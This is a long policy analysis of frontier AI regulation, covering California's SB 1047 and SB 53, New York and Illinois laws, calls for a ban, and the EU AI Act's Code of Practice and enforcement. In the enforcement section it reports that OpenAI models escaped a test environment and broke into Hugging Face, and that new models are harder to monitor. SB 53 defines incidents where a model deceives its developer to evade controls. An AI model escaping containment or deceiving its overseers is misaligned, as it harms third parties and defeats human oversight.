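Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about both state powers and lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he would allow only the narrowest preemption on frontier safety, but he sees room for it in more ordinary matters like content labels, deepfakes and child safety. His position is nearly the reverse of the FRONTIER Act, which preempts state laws on frontier safety but leaves child safety to the states. It would also alienate consumer groups like Public Knowledge, so advocates who unite against a broad preemption clause may disagree about a narrow one.

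### The bargaining over SB 1047

The choice between a weak law and none had already come up in California in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, before most of the opposition had organised.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than enforce detailed safety rules before anything went wrong, and to drop the planned Frontier Model Division. Wiener accepted many of these requests in the August amendments, which removed the division and narrowed the fines.

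Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that he thought the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, because it required safety protocols and tied them to liability. He still disliked the provisions for enforcement before harm that remained in the audit rules and in a state agency's powers.

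OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi criticised it separately. But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

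Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of whether they handled sensitive data, made critical decisions or operated in high-risk settings. He argued that it would therefore put strict standards on basic uses of large models while missing smaller ones that might be just as harmful, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

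A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a compute threshold and puts its main duties on the largest companies. His stated objection to the earlier bill applies almost equally well to SB 53, so it cannot fully explain the veto. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's duty of care, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (2025) reports that Wiener described the change as a move from liability to transparency, and that experts convened by Newsom shaped the new bill. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom had worried in public about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. The burden on companies seems to have mattered more to him than how the bill selected models.

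### Amodei's account of what went wrong

In early December 2026 Bullock wrote on X that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier safety legislation, but that the company now had to be judged by its actions. Amodei replied in a post of more than 2,200 words, in which he thanked Bullock for his work, rejected the criticism and recounted the history from SB 1047 onwards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated the post in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

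Amodei wrote that social media discussion in 2024 made the bill look likely to become law, but the real politics were very different. He said all the large companies hated it far more than they hated most legislation. He concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large company became neutral, and he didn't count Anthropic as large at the time. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, sketched alternative structures for it, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and thought he nearly succeeded. He said an investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright.

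He was more surprised by the attacks from the AI safety community, and he thought many of its members did not understand the bill's position. His most serious charge is that the community pushed too strong a bill and made it too factional online, which unintentionally helped build a lasting, partisan coalition against regulation. He believes this coalition largely shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026.

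The veto fits Amodei's view that SB 1047 was in trouble, as does CSIS's finding that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. But advocates were more flexible than his account implies. By August the bill's author had made large concessions, many of them to Anthropic. The bill was still vetoed, even though Musk supported it and Anthropic mildly favoured it. Company neutrality may have been necessary, as Amodei says, but his own compromise was not enough to secure it.

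The charge about the coalition is much harder to support. Some investors who fought SB 1047 later paid for campaigns against regulation, so the fight may well have helped them organise. But Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium complained about more than a thousand state AI bills, few of which concerned catastrophic risk. The opposition to SB 1047 also wasn't very partisan, since it included the Democrats Pelosi and Newsom. Even support for the much weaker SB 53 drew hostility. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic backed it, David Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A quieter campaign in 2024 might have made fewer enemies, but most of this coalition had other reasons to oppose regulation.

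Amodei defended SB 53 as a first step. He said Anthropic had drafted something stronger, but the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large company was neutral. Once it passed, Anthropic could push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes SB 53 played a key part in the Illinois law. Outside reporting supports some of this. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal for independent evaluations every four months, on which Anthropic disagreed with other large technology firms. Illinois enacted an audit requirement. None of the other five states had enacted a frontier law by early December, so the evidence that a first law helps pass stronger ones comes mainly from Illinois and from California's own new bills.

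The post's weakest claim is that Anthropic has always lobbied for exactly what it published. The leaked draft contradicts this, and Amodei partly concedes the point by admitting that the preemption clause was too broad. He also said the company should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he had not read the text himself. He explained that it was never a major push to pass a bill, and that he would have read every word twice if it had been. That is plausible, but the offices that received the text had no way of knowing how little attention he had paid it. Mowshowitz's worry that the text would act as an anchor applies either way.

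Amodei also asked advocates not to attribute every disagreement to Anthropic's commercial interests. He gave the example of an agency that can block model releases at will. Such an agency sounds strict, he argued, but without a disciplined process it may approve models too easily, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous. This is a fair warning against judging a law by how tough it sounds, but it is weak support for Anthropic's draft, because having to prove a case in court may make an agency bring fewer cases as well as prepare them more carefully. In June, officials with broad export powers and little process had also been strict with Fable 5.

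The post got nearly 1.9 million views within about a day, and many replies were hostile for reasons unrelated to Bullock's. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), one user asked why the head of a private company was designing American law at all. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, listed six stages of capture, from chief executives drafting their own rules to consumers losing out, and put AI at about the third. One of his stages is a regulator with broad discretion, whereas safety advocates had attacked Anthropic's draft for giving the regulator too little. A company that writes bills will probably face both complaints whatever the bills contain.

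### Asking for a ban

Some people in the community think even the stronger bills would be inadequate, because published frameworks and audits would only document progress toward a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people at nearly everything) that nobody knows how to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that only an international halt would be enough.

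The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would write much of this into American law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor list addresses the problem that a ban on superintelligence alone might apply only after someone had built it. But it also makes the definition much harder to get right. In November the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A narrower list would answer that objection but make the ban easier to avoid.

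In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Another weakness of a unilateral American ban is that it would bind only the companies that American officials can inspect.

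Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disputes the assumption about risk. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. So they argue that careful domestic regulation can't be enough and that the United States needs an agreement with China. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

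This is closer to Amodei's position than it looks. The day he replied to Bullock, Amodei also wrote that the world should pause if it could do so globally and verifiably, including China, but that the American industry should not pause alone. The disagreement is partly about how long alignment will take and partly about who should pause first. A unilateral pause might persuade China to negotiate, or it might use up the American lead and leave the US with less to bargain with. Neither side has much evidence, since no government has tried a unilateral pause with AI. Unlike a permanent statutory ban, Lifland's plan at least covers what to do if the signal fails.

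There is also a tactical case for asking for more than a legislature will give. Proposing a ban can make a weaker restriction look moderate, and a bill that fails this year can introduce an idea that passes later. Amodei's account of SB 1047 implies the opposite, that an overreaching bill mobilises opponents who then resist everything. Recent experience in California doesn't settle the question. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been well outside the range of acceptable proposals a year earlier, but he attributes the change to events rather than bolder demands.

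Few advocates choose only one strategy. Lifland wants a pause and also supports SB 27, which would slow AI research without stopping it. Casar, one of the ban's two sponsors, said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Supporters of the narrower ban, like everyone else, would have to settle whether it would stop California from going further.

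## The EU AI Act from first draft to enforcement

The European Commission proposed a single AI regulation in April 2021, before any member state had a comprehensive AI law, so the European Union never had to replace a patchwork of national laws. The AI Act has since gone through two and a half years of negotiation, a drafting exercise to fill in its details, an amendment and four months of enforcement against model developers. Safety advocates commented at every stage, so their expectations can be compared with what happened.

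### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider described in its instructions and advertising. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and listed others as "high-risk", including sorting job applications, marking exams and running a water supply. The provider of a high-risk system had to put it through a conformity assessment, a check before sale that it met rules on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

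Regulating AI by its intended use works for a product with one job, but a large language model has no single purpose. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write passable code, and OpenAI did not have to name any of these as the intended use. The dangers that advocates feared most, such as help with a biological weapon or loss of control over the model, come from a model's capabilities, and no provider would list them as intended uses. The draft would have covered a startup that turned GPT-3 into a tool for sorting CVs, but not OpenAI, so the startup would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen.

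The Council's draft of late 2021 made this gap explicit by stating that releasing a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the regulation, and that anyone who adapted one to a high-risk purpose would count as the provider. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether this was bad. One slightly favoured it, because rules written for exam-marking software would suit general AI badly, and having no rules left room for better ones. Another thought companies would escape assessment for the systems that most needed it. He proposed two changes that would still regulate models through their uses. Model developers would look for customers with unregistered high-risk uses and report them, and the assessment would require information that only the original developer had.

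### How general-purpose models got in

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made the exemption hard to defend. That December, the Council agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems through later rules. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted for duties on "foundation models", whatever their use. By October, negotiators were discussing an extra tier for "very capable" models above a compute threshold.

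The plan almost failed in November, when France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, after lobbying by the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, led the governments that wanted to keep the rules. Researchers such as Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also campaigned to keep them, through open letters, articles and private meetings. *A Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, issued by CAIML, an AI centre at the Vienna University of Technology, compared the Act to the laws that made food, medicine and aviation safer.

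The negotiators announced a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept binding rules for general-purpose models. Nobody has measured how much the campaign contributed, and the Parliament had already committed to such rules before the dispute began.

### What advocates hoped for and what they got

A grantmaker who followed EU policy for a large safety funder described the community's hopes in a post shortly after the deal. The table compares those hopes with the adopted law.

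| Hope in late 2023 | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Duties on all sufficiently capable general-purpose models | Documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models; risk duties for those with "systemic risk" |
| No open-source exemption, at least from the main safety duties | Open models escape some documentation duties, but lose that exemption if they pose systemic risk |
| Ideally, extra duties above a compute threshold | A presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which a provider may contest |
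| Room for a new AI Office to require dangerous-capability tests and security, with standards bodies adding detail | Duties to test, reduce risk, secure the model and report incidents; a code of practice supplies the detail |

On paper, the advocates got most of what they wanted. The outcome for open-source models was unclear at first. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, celebrated a newspaper report of broad exemptions, and the grantmaker could not tell from the summaries which side had won. The final text favours the advocates, which matters because the EU's low compute threshold covers some large open models that the American laws leave out.

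Under the Act, providers assess their own models and can release them without prior permission, though the authorities can intervene afterwards. The penalties are also smaller than early reports suggested. The widely quoted maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover applies to banned uses, while a provider of general-purpose models faces at most 3%.

The grantmaker thought the law would matter beyond Europe, because the EU accounts for about 17% of the world economy and developers are unlikely to train a separate model for it. He was less sure that other governments would copy the Act, because he had seen few signs of this in the US or Britain. He also listed ways the Act could go wrong, including vague rules, capture by industry and endless lawsuits. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the New York Times described the Act as a former blueprint that had become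 a cautionary tale. The newspaper cited delays to the high-risk rules, a shortage of staff and money, and fear for Europe's competitiveness.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties of providers of models with systemic risk in a few lines. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act does not specify which tests to run or which results should stop a release, so it provided for a code of practice to fill in the detail.

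The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. They started in autumn 2024, took comments from about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups, and published the final version on 10 July 2025. Nine of the thirteen worked on the safety and security chapter. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has warned about catastrophic risk since 2023, chaired the group on reducing risks. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Their vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Marta Ziosi of Oxford and Daniel Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin.

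These safety researchers drafted the text themselves, a more direct form of influence than winning an amendment. They still needed companies to sign it and the Commission to approve it.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to a sequence of steps. Suppose it is training a model that will pass the EU threshold. The Act gives it two weeks from the moment it knows this to notify the Commission, and the Code gives it four more weeks to have a safety framework in place. The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always include four:

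- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, the company works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

In its framework, the company must define in advance how much risk it will accept, normally through tiers based on the model's capabilities. For cyber offence, a low tier might be finding known flaws in old software, and a high tier might be breaking into a well-defended company network without help. The company must leave a safety margin because its tests may miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out. If a model proves too dangerous, the company must add safeguards and assess it again, or hold it back.

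The company sends the AI Office a report on each model with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. Independent outside evaluators must also examine the model, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

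The main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Some companies' frameworks also have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them consider releasing an unsafe model if a competitor has already done so. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and proper procedures. This limits the clauses, but companies could still use them in a race between developers, when they would be most tempted to do so.

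Critics outside the safety community complained that the drafters had neglected other harms. A draft in March 2025 made it optional to assess several risks, including those to fundamental rights. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) told the Commission's technology chief to reject any code that did not protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Brando Benifei had led the Parliament's work on the Act and Carme Artigas had negotiated for the Council, so they knew what the legislators had intended. The drafters only partly satisfied them, because the final Code leaves risks to fundamental rights off its compulsory list of four but directs companies to consider them when looking for further dangers.

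Campaigners also objected to how the Code was drafted. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cited research in which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the Code. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the Code, saying it went beyond the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

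Signing the Code has a limited legal effect. The Commission treats the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at its request. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, points out that only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a company has complied. By then, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. In practice, Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, signatories can expect more trust and fewer questions than other companies.

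### The Omnibus and the argument over the rest of the Act

Pressure to reopen the Act was growing as the drafters finished the Code. On 9 July 2025, 52 organisations and experts wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. *Open letter* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, described the Act's protections as "hard-won" and asked the Commission to enforce the law instead of unravelling it. The Commission proposed amendments anyway that November, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

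Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It postpones the main high-risk rules by 16 months and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year. It also adds a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

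The delay was partly for practical reasons. Companies were supposed to follow harmonised standards for high-risk systems, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. National governments were also late. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervision, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

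The Omnibus did not change the systemic-risk duties or their enforcement date. People who care mainly about catastrophic risk therefore had to decide whether the rest of the Act was worth defending.

Rights groups wanted to keep the whole Act. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* said that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament had all proposed changes that weakened core safeguards, and that more than 133 organisations and experts had opposed reopening the Act. Some members of the safety community also defended the high-risk rules. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum considered them very reasonable for systems that help decide prison sentences, promotions or asylum claims. He added that critics often blame the Act for delayed product launches that other EU laws caused.

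Simon Grimm disagrees in *Let Europeans use AI*, written while legislators were still debating the Omnibus. He describes a hypothetical maths teacher who spends a weekend building a tool that sets homework based on each pupil's quiz results. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes. He thinks the tool would count as high-risk because it evaluates learning. The teacher would then need a risk management system, data governance measures, an entry in an EU database and, in a public school, an assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights. His other examples are an electrician's program for assigning staff to jobs and a small water utility's program for adjusting valves. As AI makes such tools trivial to build, he expects people across Europe to trigger these rules thousands of times a week.

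He would cut the high-risk rules and keep those on systemic risk, which apply only to the most powerful models. He thinks safety advocates don't talk about the harm the high-risk rules do, possibly because they fear that any change would spread to the rules they care about. He advises them to speak up, because it would earn them credibility with people outside the safety community. He predicts that if they don't, frustration with the Act will grow until politicians cut its best parts along with its worst.

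Economists make a similar argument based on growth. In their newsletter, Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano, a former member of the European Parliament, and Pieter Garicano criticise the Act for the paperwork and overlapping authorities a small company faces before it has customers. They worry mainly about Europe's weak productivity, so they have less reason than Grimm to protect any part of the Act for its own sake.

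Grimm's first example, a homework tool, is his weakest. One reader replied that the tool might not use AI once it was running, in which case the Act would not apply. Grimm admits he isn't a lawyer. Another reader wanted more care with any tool that changes how children learn, and thought each required step might be reasonable. The water utility is a better example, because controlling valves to prevent burst pipes plausibly counts as a safety function in critical infrastructure. Grimm also cites compliance costs under the EU's data protection law of $1.7 million for smaller companies and up to $70 million for large ones. Those figures show that a European digital law can be expensive, but they are a poor guide to the AI Act's costs, because many more businesses handle personal data than use AI for a high-risk purpose.

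Grimm is right that many advocates concentrate on the frontier rules. For example, Uuk's summary of the November 2026 open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain mentions no position on the high-risk rules. Such groups may be silent for tactical reasons, as Grimm suspects, or simply because they work on frontier models. The fear he attributes to them has not come true so far, as legislators reopened the Act but left the systemic-risk duties intact. Speaking out also has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. Digital rights and children's groups have been among the Act's most persistent defenders, and they would have less reason to protect the systemic-risk rules if safety advocates helped remove the rules those groups care about.

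The delay has not settled the argument. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a law professor who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU has only gained time. Legislators will face the same demands again before the main high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

### Enforcement since August 2026

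The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also accept a provider's commitments and make them legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

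In July, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to be more active. The Commission first used its powers in late August. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their special duties. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

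The Commission's tone hardened as more incidents became public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". The Commission also raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents for the first time, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal probes could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not yet announced a fine or ordered a model off the market.

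The Commission may have trouble proving a violation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission can point to its 2025 guidelines, which count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and signatories of the Code have promised to manage systemic risks from that point. But the Code cannot widen the Act, and a court would have to decide whether the Act's duties applied to a model that nobody outside the company could yet use. Advocates consider this a serious gap because the escape they had warned about happened during such testing.

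The three groups behind the November letter want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much compute a company used or what its tests found. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined the letter. Some politicians outside the safety community are also dissatisfied. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

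The AI Office has few staff to check companies' declarations. The enforcement team that the Commission presented in July has 38 members, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for general-purpose models alone. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a lead scientific adviser and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These will help the office find problems, but its own staff still have to build the cases. The Omnibus gave them more work by making the office responsible for many AI products whose makers also built the underlying model.

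The EU's enforcement of its law on large online platforms suggests how quickly AI Act cases are likely to move. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the platform law in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect, and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case opened against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 would lead to a decision at the end of 2028. Binding commitments could come much sooner, but only if a company offered them.

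## From company safety policies to legal duties: SB 53

Safety researchers first proposed the kind of safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. They suggested that companies adopt such frameworks voluntarily and that governments could later write laws based on what the companies had learned. California did this two years after the first policy appeared, but by then the proposal no longer included its most demanding part, a commitment to stop.

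### The first policies

Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A week later ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, described the general idea behind such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The group credited Paul Christiano with much of the thinking and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing.

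METR wanted a company's policy to name the capabilities that would make further development unsafe, the protections the company needed, and the tests that would give early warning. If a model passed a limit and the company could not quickly strengthen its protections to match, the company would pause development. METR also wanted the policy to explain how outsiders could check that the company was following its commitments.

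In METR's example, if tests show that a model could guide a terrorist through building a biological weapon, the company must make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help, and that no terrorist can steal the weights. If it can't prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft, it must protect the weights as well as possible and stop developing more models with such abilities until its security improves. For a model that could automate AI research, METR thought adequate protection might require major scientific advances, and that a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

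METR expected the idea to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who feared advanced AI would get a halt if the tests found danger, and those who thought it was too early to worry would lose little if the tests found none. This depended on accurate tests, and METR admitted that the science of testing for catastrophic risk was very new.

Some people in the community wanted an immediate pause instead. Supporters of the new policies replied that pause campaigners had no concrete proposal. Other readers worried that governments would accept company policies in place of laws. A month after publication, METR edited its page to clarify that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

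Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability to the safeguards they required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the less direct original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures.

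### Seoul, the veto and the expert report

The British and South Korean governments took the idea to other companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitments therefore still included a pause, but each company chose its own thresholds and tests. CSIS rates them among the lightest of the nine documents it compared, and thinks the text was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

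SB 1047 would have replaced these promises with a legal ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and based its principles on "trust but verify". Companies would disclose more about their risks and safety work, and outsiders would have better ways to check it. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, lists the results of companies' test attacks on their own models among the possible disclosures. It also describes a possible public registry of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medicines.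 The experts favoured third-party evaluation and wide protection for whistleblowers. They focused on producing evidence, and a commitment to halt development was no longer central.

### How the bill narrowed

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to follow the experts' report. The California State Assembly analysis from that month describes a new duty to hire an outside auditor every year. This duty would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. SB 53 had already reduced SB 1047's shutdown requirement to a disclosure requirement.

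Most of SB 53's stronger provisions were removed within weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and attributes them to "opposition concerns".

| Subject | Before the late amendments | Signed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
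| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

The legislature publishes no record of who proposes individual edits, so it is hard to tell who asked for which change. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, but his staff confirmed talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill.

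Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

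### What the Act requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

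Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must provide mostly basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the Act does not specify who may ask to see it.

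Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

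Developers must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that doesn't publish its required transparency report therefore breaks the law but can't be fined under the Act's penalty section.

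The fine is small for the companies that do face one. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. At that rate, it took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. A company that commits many violations could owe much more, and a public lawsuit might hurt it more than the fine would.

### New York and Illinois

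Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. It also adds registration, rulemaking by a state office and higher fines for repeat violations. According to CSIS, legislators removed the first version's requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. The final act has no whistleblower chapter because New York's general employment law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

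Illinois's SB 315 restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. The state's House passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, despite opposition from the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had backed all three state laws, called it "the next step in AI safety". Transformer inferred from the endorsements that the companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome. Their support makes an audit requirement easier to pass elsewhere, though it may mean that they expect audits to change little.

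### Companies that set their own standard

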